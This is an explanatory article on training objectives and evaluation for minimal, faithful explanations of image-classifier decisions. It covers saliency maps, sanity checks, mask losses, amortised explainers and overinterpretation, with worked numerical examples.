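# Training objectives for minimal, faithful explanations of classifier decisions

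## Sufficient explanations and saliency maps

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The most probable class is the input's label. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why one photograph was labeled "tennis racket" and another "washbasin". Explanation methods therefore point to parts of the input. A *saliency map* ranks every pixel or word by importance using a score, which most methods compute from gradients. A *sufficient explanation* is a part of the input that keeps the label when everything else is removed, and it is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

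Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, take a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50, a standard image network, labels "tennis racket". They cover most of the picture with a uniform colour and run the network on the result. The network still assigns the label from either of two patches that overlap the racket, with a confidence (the probability of that class) of about 0.23 for each. It also assigns the label from a patch of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25.

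In symbols, the photograph is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with one entry per feature (here a pixel), and the classifier is $f$. A *mask* $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 removes it. The network still needs an input of full size, so something has to go where the removed features were. That something is the *fill* $z$: zeros, a blur, noise, or samples from data. The network then receives

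$$m \odot x + (1-m) \odot z,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. With zeros as the fill this reduces to $e = m \odot x$, and $e$ is the *explanation*. In the tennis photograph, one such mask is 1 on a patch of the shorts and 0 everywhere else.

### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

An on/off mask picks out a set $S$ of kept features. Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for the input that has its original values on $S$ and the fill everywhere else. Then $S$ is *sufficient* when

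$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j .$$

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency by how the features outside the explanation are filled in. An explanation has baseline sufficiency if the label stays the same under one fixed fill, probabilistic sufficiency if it stays the same under most random fills, and robust sufficiency if it stays the same under every fill in some range.

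The test for necessity reverses the test for sufficiency. We replace only $S$ by the fill, keep the rest of the input, and call the features in $S$ *necessary* if the label changes. Neither property implies the other. For example, one racket patch is sufficient in the tennis photograph, but removing it leaves the other patch and the shorts, so the label may well stay the same.

Preserving the label is a weak requirement, because a set of pixels can meet it with very low confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a washbasin that ResNet50 recognises with a confidence of 0.6. The small sufficient set they extract is still classified as a washbasin, but with a confidence of 0.04, which is enough only because every other class scores lower. A larger set that is both sufficient and necessary, which they call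 complete, scores 0.757, higher than the whole image, and the rest of the image is classified as "toilet seat". They had to keep 82% of the image to match the original confidence of 0.6.

Some researchers instead set a threshold on confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), the kept part of the image must retain a high fraction of the class's probability on the full image, and *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) sets that fraction at 90%. Chockler and colleagues object that a threshold alone admits sub-images for which the class is not the top one, and that a single photograph can then have thousands of "explanations". The objection is strongest when the classifier is unsure about the full image. 90% of 0.6 is 0.54, which is still a majority, but 90% of 0.46 is about 0.41, which another class could exceed.

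"Minimal" also has two meanings. A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it is sufficient. It is *cardinality-minimal* if the input has no smaller sufficient set. Suppose a classifier returns a positive label whenever feature 1 is present or features 2 and 3 are both present, and an input has all three. Then {1} and {2, 3} are both subset-minimal, since dropping any feature from either one loses the label, but only {1} is cardinality-minimal. Every cardinality-minimal set is also subset-minimal. For neural networks with standard ReLU units, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a cardinality-minimal set is NP-complete even with one fixed fill, so methods that work at scale only approximate one.

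Subset-minimality is hard to check for image classifiers because adding more of the original image to a sufficient set can change the label. Kelly and Chockler give a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels that gets the same label. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (10 or 20; the paper gives both figures) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and restoring all the pixels changes it back to "ladybug". If adding pixels never changed the label of a sufficient set, removing each pixel in turn would be enough to check minimality, because if the label changed every time, no smaller subset could be sufficient. Without that guarantee, a set can lose its label whenever any one pixel is removed and still contain a much smaller sufficient subset, which a search that removes one pixel at a time will not find.

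A minimal explanation also doesn't have to be unique, as the racket and the shorts show. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports a search over 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard image-recognition collection, with each photograph cut into a 7 × 7 grid. About 30% had more than one minimal sufficient explanation, when any two explanations could share at most one of the 49 patches. This figure depends on the coarse grid and the 90% rule. Chockler and colleagues prove that, at the level of pixels, the number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially. A method that returns only one explanation may therefore leave out others, such as the patch of shorts.

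### Faithful and plausible

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier used, and *plausibility* is how right it looks to a person. The shorts are an implausible explanation for "tennis racket", which is why a person auditing the network would want to know about them. A method that always returned the racket would look better but hide a fault in the network. Kelly and Chockler note that nothing in training requires a classifier to use cues that people would recognise.

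Sufficient sets depend a good deal on the network as well as the object in the picture. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared minimal sufficient sets across image networks and found that their size and position vary with the architecture. The ConvNeXt and EVA families differed markedly from the others. Misclassified images had larger sets than correctly classified ones.

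The same distinction matters in medicine. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) look for small edits that change a classifier's output from "healthy" to "diseased". An edit that resembles no real disease is useless for showing what pathology looks like, but it may be the most valuable result for auditing the classifier, because it exposes a decision based on something other than pathology.

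Sufficiency does not guarantee faithfulness. A scrap of clothing on a blank background is an *out-of-distribution input*, unlike anything in the training photographs, and Bassan and colleagues warn that tests on such inputs can misjudge whether a set is sufficient. The network's answer on the scrap alone is also not enough evidence that it relied on the scrap when classifying the full photograph.

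### Three saliency maps

The oldest of the three maps is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is $w^\top x + b$; there the size of $w_i$ directly gives the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So the map is

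$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial s_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right| ,$$

where $s_c$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax, the last step that turns scores into probabilities. (For colour images they take the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.) One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. It measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly.

Very slight changes can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (for images, usually a black picture) to the actual input:

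$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the output being explained, such as the probability of one class. The values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the map divides the difference in output between baseline and input among the features. In the flat example $x$ gets the full credit of 1. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough. Other paths from baseline to input also give values with the correct sum, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values.

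Grad-CAM works on regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, go to the last convolutional layer of the network, whose output is a stack of small grids $A^k$, one for each learned channel $k$. They average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight for the channel, add up the grids with those weights, and set negative values to zero (the ReLU in the formula):

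$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big),$$

with $Z$ the number of cells in a grid. For the networks VGG and AlexNet the result is a mere 14 × 14 cells, which they stretch over the image. It shows roughly where the channels that raise the score for class $c$ are active. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gives nearly the same picture for both classes.

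Selvaraju and colleagues argued for Grad-CAM partly on the grounds that it locates objects. Boxes drawn from its maps missed the object in 56.5% of cases on the network VGG-16, against 61.1% for the plain gradient. But this test measures agreement with the people who annotated the objects. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf, which a box test would count as an error even though the classifier may be using it.

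### Two features that separate sensitivity from sufficiency

None of the three formulas measures whether a part of the input is enough to keep the label. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference between saliency and sufficiency largely to redundancy, because a pixel can strongly affect the output even when the same information is available elsewhere in the image. They add that the decision can still need a pixel with a small gradient.

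Two features suffice to show this. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2),$$

with a positive label when $f \ge 0.5$, and the input $x = (1, 1)$. The function is the one that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use to show how gradients fail once an output has reached its ceiling.

At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing one feature at a time doesn't change the output either, because $f(1,0) = f(0,1) = f(1,1) = 1$. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline follows the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both partial derivatives are 1 while $2\alpha < 1$ and 0 after that, so each feature gets $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the two add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$, as required. If removed features are set to zero, either feature alone keeps the positive label, but the empty set gives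 0 and loses it. The minimal sufficient explanations are therefore {1} and {2}.

All of these answers are correct. The gradient shows that no small change matters, and Integrated Gradients divides the credit equally between the two features. But any threshold on (0.5, 0.5) keeps both features or neither, so it cannot return {1}. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight-line path treats features fairly, which guarantees the tie. Adding features in order of rank until the original label returns would produce {1} or {2}, but this requires breaking the tie arbitrarily and testing the classifier at each step.

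Conversely, a feature can be necessary for the label and still receive zero attribution. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, a case that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss for other reasons, Integrated Gradients from zero gives all the credit to feature 1, because $x_1$ determines the output along the whole path. If the label is still positive for outputs of at least 0.5, removing feature 2 lowers the output to 0 and changes the label.

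| | $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Minimal sufficient sets, zero fill | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| Smallest removals that change the label | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |

### The 2018 sanity checks

For some years, much of the evidence for saliency maps was that they often looked convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the classifier at all. In their first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. If a map barely changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In their second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of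 them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. An edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produced strikingly similar pictures.

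With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the ranking by signed value lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline remained because the formula multiplies the gradients by $x - x'$, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

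Later work has criticized the sanity checks themselves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) trace the problem to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map highlights it, and a random network's map may highlight it too. The two maps then agree regardless of the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this flaw, including one that pairs photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of the two determining the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to choose between methods.

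Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with the randomisation test. First, the usual similarity score is lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that outputs pure noise gets close to the best possible result. This favours gradient maps, which are noisy. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake in an image, that patch cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers are, so a faithful map must leave it blank before and after randomisation, and some similarity between the maps is a sign of accuracy. When they covered high-scoring regions and measured how far the output fell (a form of deletion test), Guided Backpropagation clearly beat both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in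 the randomisation test. They also cite other researchers' finding that Integrated Gradients passes the 2018 test if the maps keep their signs.

So the verdict against Guided Backpropagation is less secure than it looked in 2018. The basic requirement that an explanation must depend on the classifier has held up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only as a complementary diagnostic. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the rank correlation between explanations falls from 1 to 0 when the researchers re-initialise the part of the model that represents the classes. This drop is expected, because the terms of that explanation add up almost exactly to the model's score.

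The randomization test still gave a useful result when *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied it to LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of an image by hiding them in various combinations. With every layer randomized, their maps kept a structural correlation of about 0.86 with the originals, although the ranking of the pixels had largely changed. Both methods take their segments from the image before the classifier is used. Any method that builds its masks from such segments will also get its outlines from the image, so a neat boundary around an object is not evidence that the classifier used the object.

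## The basic objective: keep the answer and shrink the input

The smallest sufficient set is too hard to find exactly, so *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), like most work on images, solves a relaxed problem. Usually the mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts them to lower a loss. One term of the loss grows as the classifier's output on the explanation moves away from its output on the full input, and another grows with the size of the mask.

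Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, use nearly every term in common use, which makes their loss a convenient one to take apart. They explain a frozen ResNet-18, a small image network, on ImageNet photographs. (Their loss also matches activations inside the network and asks the label to survive random backgrounds.)

### Keeping the label or the whole distribution

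Write $p = f(x)$ for the probabilities on the full input, $q = f(e)$ for those on the explanation, and $y$ for the label of the full input. The two usual output terms are

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log q_y, \qquad L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The cross-entropy $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ depends only on the probability of the label. Suppose $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. An explanation with $q = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$ has the same cross-entropy, 0.51, as one that reproduces $p$ exactly, although the probabilities of the second and third classes are swapped. The KL divergence is 0 for the exact copy and 0.22 for the other. Cross-entropy also keeps falling as the label's probability rises above its original value. At $q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$ it drops to 0.11, while the KL divergence rises to 0.36.

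A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee the same label when two classes are nearly tied. If $p = (0.46, 0.44, 0.10)$ and the explanation swaps the first two values, the divergence is below 0.001 but the label changes. A cross-entropy below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ does guarantee the label, because the label then has more than half of the probability. However, an explanation can also keep the label at a higher cross-entropy. The washbasin that kept its label with a confidence of 0.04 has a cross-entropy of 3.2, so an optimiser would keep adding pixels to an explanation that is already sufficient.

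Suhail and colleagues use both terms. With equal weights, the sum is lowest when $q_y = (1 + p_y)/2$ and every other probability is half its original value, which for the example is $(0.8, 0.15, 0.05)$. The combined loss therefore favors higher confidence than the classifier had on the full input. For a photograph of an EntleBucher, a Swiss herding dog, their explanation keeps about 5% of the pixels, and the classifier is more confident on it than on the whole picture. Suhail and colleagues attribute this to the removal of irrelevant background. That may be right, but their loss rewards extra confidence directly, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the background had lowered the classifier's confidence.

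### The price of a feature

The area penalty is $\lambda \|m\|_1$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the mask's entries. It puts a price of $\lambda$ on each feature. A classifier with three features is enough to see what the price does. Let the probability of the positive class be $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with

$$z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2,$$

so that the label is positive when $z > 0$. The input is $(1,1,1)$, removed features are 0, and the loss is the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the number of features kept. Since the weights fall from 3 to 1, the best set of each size takes the features in order. The table gives the total loss at three prices, with the lowest in bold.

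| Kept | $z$ | Cross-entropy | Total, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Total, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 2.127 | 2.127 | 2.127 | **2.127** |
| {1} | 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 | **0.813** | 2.313 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 0.049 | **0.249** | 1.049 | 4.049 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 0.018 | 0.318 | 1.518 | 6.018 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the best mask is {1, 2}. It is sufficient but not minimal, because feature 1 alone keeps the positive label. Feature 2 stays because it raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.95, which lowers the cross-entropy by 0.265 at a price of 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the best mask is {1}, the cardinality-minimal explanation. At $\lambda = 2$ the best mask is empty: its logit is −2, so the label is lost, and the optimiser has still done its job correctly. (KL divergence in place of cross-entropy selects the same three masks.)

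Minimizing the loss selects {1} for any $\lambda$ between 0.265 and 1.814. Those limits depend on the classifier and the input, so a single $\lambda$ for a whole collection of photographs can keep unnecessary features in some and fail to preserve the label in others. The label therefore has to be checked afterwards. In pictures of dogs, Suhail and colleagues likewise show that the explanation a reader sees depends on the weights. With heavy weights on area and smoothness, the mask shrinks to a small patch, and as the weights are lowered, it spreads to the whole animal.

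### Fractions and thresholds

The table includes only masks that keep or remove whole features. Allowing fractional entries lowers the loss slightly. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the true optimum is about $(1, 0.05, 0)$, with a loss of 0.812 against 0.813 for {1}, and at $\lambda = 2$ it is about $(0.44, 0, 0)$, which still gives the wrong label. Neither mask makes clear which features are in the explanation. In an image, a value of 0.44 is a darkened pixel, from which the classifier can still extract a lot of information.

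The *binarisation penalty* $|m - m^2|$, summed over the features, is zero when $m$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $m$ is one half. Its slope is $1 - 2m$, so it pushes values below one half down and values above one half up. In the example, a penalty weight of 0.04 is enough to reduce feature 2's leftover 0.05 to zero. However, if $m$ for a useful pixel happens to drift below one half early on, the penalty then pushes it towards zero and can exclude the pixel permanently.

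A hard threshold guarantees an on/off mask: keep a feature if its value exceeds 0.5. But the threshold is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and training stops. The *straight-through estimator* gets around this by applying the threshold on the way forward and pretending on the way back that it was the identity. The classifier then receives a true on/off mask, and the gradient computed for that mask updates the hidden values behind it. (The binarisation penalty has to act on those hidden values, because after the threshold it is always zero.)

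This gradient is only approximate, so following it can move the mask away from the best one. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the best mask is {1}. At that mask, the estimated slope for feature 2 is $-2 \times 0.269 + 0.5 = -0.04$, so each plain gradient step slightly raises the feature's hidden value. Once the value passes 0.5, the mask becomes {1, 2} and the slope jumps to $-2 \times 0.047 + 0.5 = 0.41$, so the next step lowers the value below 0.5 again. The mask keeps alternating this way and never settles, though it is {1} in about eleven steps out of twelve.

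*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) uses random masks instead, on a classifier that looks for anomalies in changing networks. Each mask value is

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the example, $\omega$ is the learned score, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At high temperature most values lie near one half, and at low temperature most lie near 0 or 1. Training begins at $\tau = 5$ and ends at 0.5. Every step has an honest gradient, at the cost of noise and of a mask that is never exactly on/off.

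### Smoothness

Area and binarisation penalties are indifferent to where the kept pixels are. *Total variation* adds up the differences between neighbours:

$$L_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_{i,j} \big( |m_{i,j} - m_{i+1,j}| + |m_{i,j} - m_{i,j+1}| \big).$$

A block of 10 × 10 kept pixels has a penalty of 40 under this formula, one unit for each step along its border, while a hundred scattered pixels have a penalty of 400. The penalty therefore favours compact patches. A version that squares the differences also favours blurred edges, because a gradual drop from 1 to 0 over ten pixels adds only 0.1 to the penalty, while a sudden drop adds 1.

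People find compact patches easier to read, but the main technical reason for the penalty is that without it, the mask itself can fool the classifier. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a photograph that a network confidently classifies as a tabby cat. Multiplying the photograph by a mask with barely visible variations makes the network stop classifying it as a cat. The mask has added a pattern to the image without removing anything a person would call evidence.

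### From weighted penalties to a fixed area

Optimised masks of this kind go back to Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They describe two "games". The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score of class $c$, and the deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys it:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(m), \qquad \min_m \; \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + f_c(m),$$

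with $f_c(m)$ short for the class probability on the masked image. These correspond to sufficient and necessary features. Fong and Vedaldi put the probability itself into the loss, not its logarithm, and this changes when the label is lost. In the three-feature example, the empty mask wins from $\lambda = 0.61$ upwards instead of 1.81, because a probability can fall by at most 1 while a cross-entropy can grow without limit.

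Fong and Vedaldi ran most of their experiments with the deletion game on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. Without safeguards, the optimisation produced artefacts. The mask for a photograph of a cup had swirls along the rim, and the mask for another photograph added sharp shapes to the sky but left the pole that should have been deleted. To prevent this, they learned a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values, enlarged it, penalised its variation, and shifted it at random by a few pixels during the 300 steps of optimisation. To check that the masks did not depend on fine detail, they blurred and thresholded the masks and applied them to 5,000 images with three different fills. The class probability fell quickly with all three.

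The masks also revealed things a person would not have guessed. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. In a picture of a truck, a competing saliency method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. A mask can be tested this way because it implies a definite prediction about how the score will change when a region is removed.

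Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected to the weighted sum. A class score, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area and define $m_a$ as the highest-scoring smooth mask whose area is exactly a fraction $a$ of the image. The explanation is the mask with the smallest $a$ whose score reaches a chosen level.

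"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" enforces the mask's area by sorting its values and penalising their squared distance from a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. A mask matches this list only if it has the right area and all its values are 0 or 1, so a single penalty enforces both properties. The penalty's weight is set as high as numerical stability allows, and its exact value then hardly matters. The mask is smooth by construction, so smoothness needs no penalty.

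In the three-feature example, a budget of one feature returns {1} and a budget of two returns {1, 2}, without a per-feature penalty to set. Instead, we must choose what score counts as enough. If a positive label is enough, the answer is {1}. If the mask must match the full input's score, as in most of Fong and colleagues' experiments, the answer is all three features, which give a logit of 4. In photographs, by contrast, part of an image can score higher than the whole. For a picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image was enough to exceed the full image's score.

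Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask could reach the same score. This holds only if the optimiser has found the best mask of every size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. They did find that the score rose with mask area up to the chosen size for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images. This is consistent with the ladybug image whose predicted class changed to newt when a few pixels were added. They compared the best masks they found at a handful of sizes, whereas the ladybug's extra pixels had not been chosen to raise the score.

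This method is slow because each mask takes 1,600 steps, and finding the smallest adequate area requires computing a mask for each of several areas.

### One network for all images

An *amortised explainer* moves the optimisation into training. A second network takes an image and outputs a mask. Training updates this network using the loss averaged over many images, while the classifier stays frozen. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) explains that image masks usually stay continuous in this setup because multiplying pixels by real numbers is differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through the frozen classifier to the explainer.

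Dabkowski and Gal built such a network in 2017, in parallel with Fong and Vedaldi's work on single images. Their loss combines both games:

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{area}(m) - \log f_c(m) + \lambda_3 f_c(1-m)^{\lambda_4}.$$

The last term penalizes the probability of the class when only the rest of the image remains. Setting $\lambda_4$ to 0.3 keeps the gradient strong even when that probability is already small. The network also takes a class as input, so it can produce a mask for either the cat or the dog in the same picture. At first it ignored the class and always masked the main object. The fix was to give a wrong class in 30% of the training examples and apply only the area penalty for those examples, which makes an empty mask the right answer. After training on 250,000 ImageNet images, the network produced more than a hundred masks a second.

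The Explainer network of Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Classify*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, handles photographs with several labelled objects. It outputs one mask for every class at once. During training, the masks of the classes present merge into a target mask, and those of all other classes merge into a second mask that should stay empty. The loss has four terms:

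- a cross-entropy on the image under the target mask;
- a negative entropy on the remainder, which is lowest when the classifier's probabilities there are uniform;
- an area term, which penalises the average size of both merged masks and also keeps each correct class's mask between a minimum and a maximum area;
- total variation.

The Explainer's masks are much more specific to their class than earlier ones. On test photographs that contain a cat, the classifier (VGG-16) gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. This fell to 61% under the Explainer's cat mask and to 6% under its dog mask. When Stalder and colleagues trained the same network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the figures were 73% under the cat mask and 59% under the dog mask. The older loss does better on sufficiency, but its dog mask leaves most of the picture in place, including the cat.

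The choice of $y$ affects what the explainer learns. *P-TAME* (2025), a recent amortised explainer, trains on the class that the frozen classifier predicts. Stalder and colleagues train on the photographs' correct labels, assuming that the classifier gets nearly all of its training images right. When the classifier is wrong, their Explainer gets a lower loss by finding the labelled object than by finding what the classifier responded to. They mention rare test images on which the strongest mask belongs to a class that the classifier did not rank first, and suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier. Such a mask is a mistaken explanation even if it finds the right object. However, the Explainer did follow the classifier's mistake in one photograph without a bottle, producing a bottle mask when the classifier gave "bottle" more than 60%.

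### One mask at a time, or all at once

*What You See is What You Classify* reports that explaining 1,000 photographs from the COCO collection takes almost 34 hours with extremal perturbations and 34 seconds with the Explainer, both on VGG-16. Training the Explainer took up to two days, so its total time, including training, is lower after roughly 1,400 images. On the smaller VOC collection, where training took up to 12 hours, the figure is about 420. It takes more images to make up the training time when the competing method is faster. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer that ranks pixels by importance. Training takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. The explainer breaks even after about 1,200 images against a method that optimises each image for 14 seconds, and after about 14,000 against one that needs only 1.2 seconds.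 A new classifier requires training the explainer again.

Stability is harder to judge. Dabkowski and Gal argue that a mask optimised for one image overfits to it and becomes blurry and imprecise, while a network trained to produce masks for every image is less likely to introduce artefacts. As evidence, they report that boxes drawn from their masks missed the object in 36.9% of ImageNet images, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks on the same classifier. But agreement with human boxes measures plausibility, and their explainer started from a ResNet-50 that had already learned something about where objects are from ImageNet. They also tested an explainer without the pretrained part on small images, but for that test they show only sample masks, which look reasonable.

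An image may also have several minimal explanations. Optimising a mask for that image finds only one of them, and starting the optimisation from a different point may lead to another. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) therefore collects as many as its search can find. An amortised explainer returns the same mask every time, which is more convenient but still gives only one explanation.

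The serious weakness of amortised explainers is that they don't use the classifier once they are trained. Schinagl and colleagues demonstrate this with a planted shortcut. They trained a vision transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) for one more epoch with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. Its accuracy on sunglasses with a circle rose to 100%. The explainer, which they had trained on the original network, still produced a map highlighting the usual features of the class, because the circle was the only change in its input. The map moved to the circle only after they ran a few gradient steps through the altered classifier for that image.

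Those extra steps are per-image optimisation with a good starting point. Three of them raise the time per image from 0.016 to 0.55 seconds, and they also improve the explainer's scores on ordinary photographs. They seem well worth the extra time in an audit, where the interesting cases are those missing from the training images.

Schinagl and colleagues also report that an explainer trained for one vision transformer works nearly as well on another, losing about 9% on their main score. They count this as an advantage, but it could equally mean that the explainer has learned where objects usually are, which is much the same for every classifier.

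### Confident labels from 5% of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) shrank the input while keeping the label, with no smoothness penalty. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Their search removes one pixel at a time, always the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, until none are left. The last pixels removed form the explanation. For three standard networks, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average to keep a confidence of 99%, and the results look like scattered dots.

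They then kept 5% of the pixels in every test image, about 51, and set the rest to zero. ResNet18 classified these reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, against 95.2% on the full images. When the 5% was chosen at random, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Four people who saw a sample of the images with the selected 5% classified 19.2% correctly, and 68.2% when half of the pixels were visible. People recognise about 94% of the full images.

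ImageNet pictures are too large for this search, so Carter and colleagues remove pixels a hundred at a time in an order given by gradients. Inception v3 has 73.9% accuracy on the selected 10% of pixels, compared with 77.2% on full images. The sufficient pixels for a pizza were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

One reading is that the explanations are at fault. The network was never trained on pictures that are 95% black, and the search tries about half a million masked versions of a single CIFAR-10 image to find ones that keep the network's confidence high. A search that large may find patterns that play no part in classifying the whole picture. The subsets are also specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified the first one's subsets with only 25.8% accuracy. The location of the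 pixels also depends on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version favours the edges of the picture and the original version does not, so sufficient pixels near the border are weaker evidence that a network relies on backgrounds.

Carter and colleagues argue instead that the subsets show what the network responds to. The method leaves the kept pixels unaltered, so it adds no misleading pattern to them, although the black surroundings are new. The effect also persists after calibration, which corrects overconfident probabilities. Their main argument is that new networks trained only on the 5% remnants reached 92% to 95% accuracy on the remnants of new images, while networks trained and tested on random pixels reached about 50%. They conclude that the remnants carry real statistical signals in the data, and that a faithful explanation of such a network should look like nonsense.

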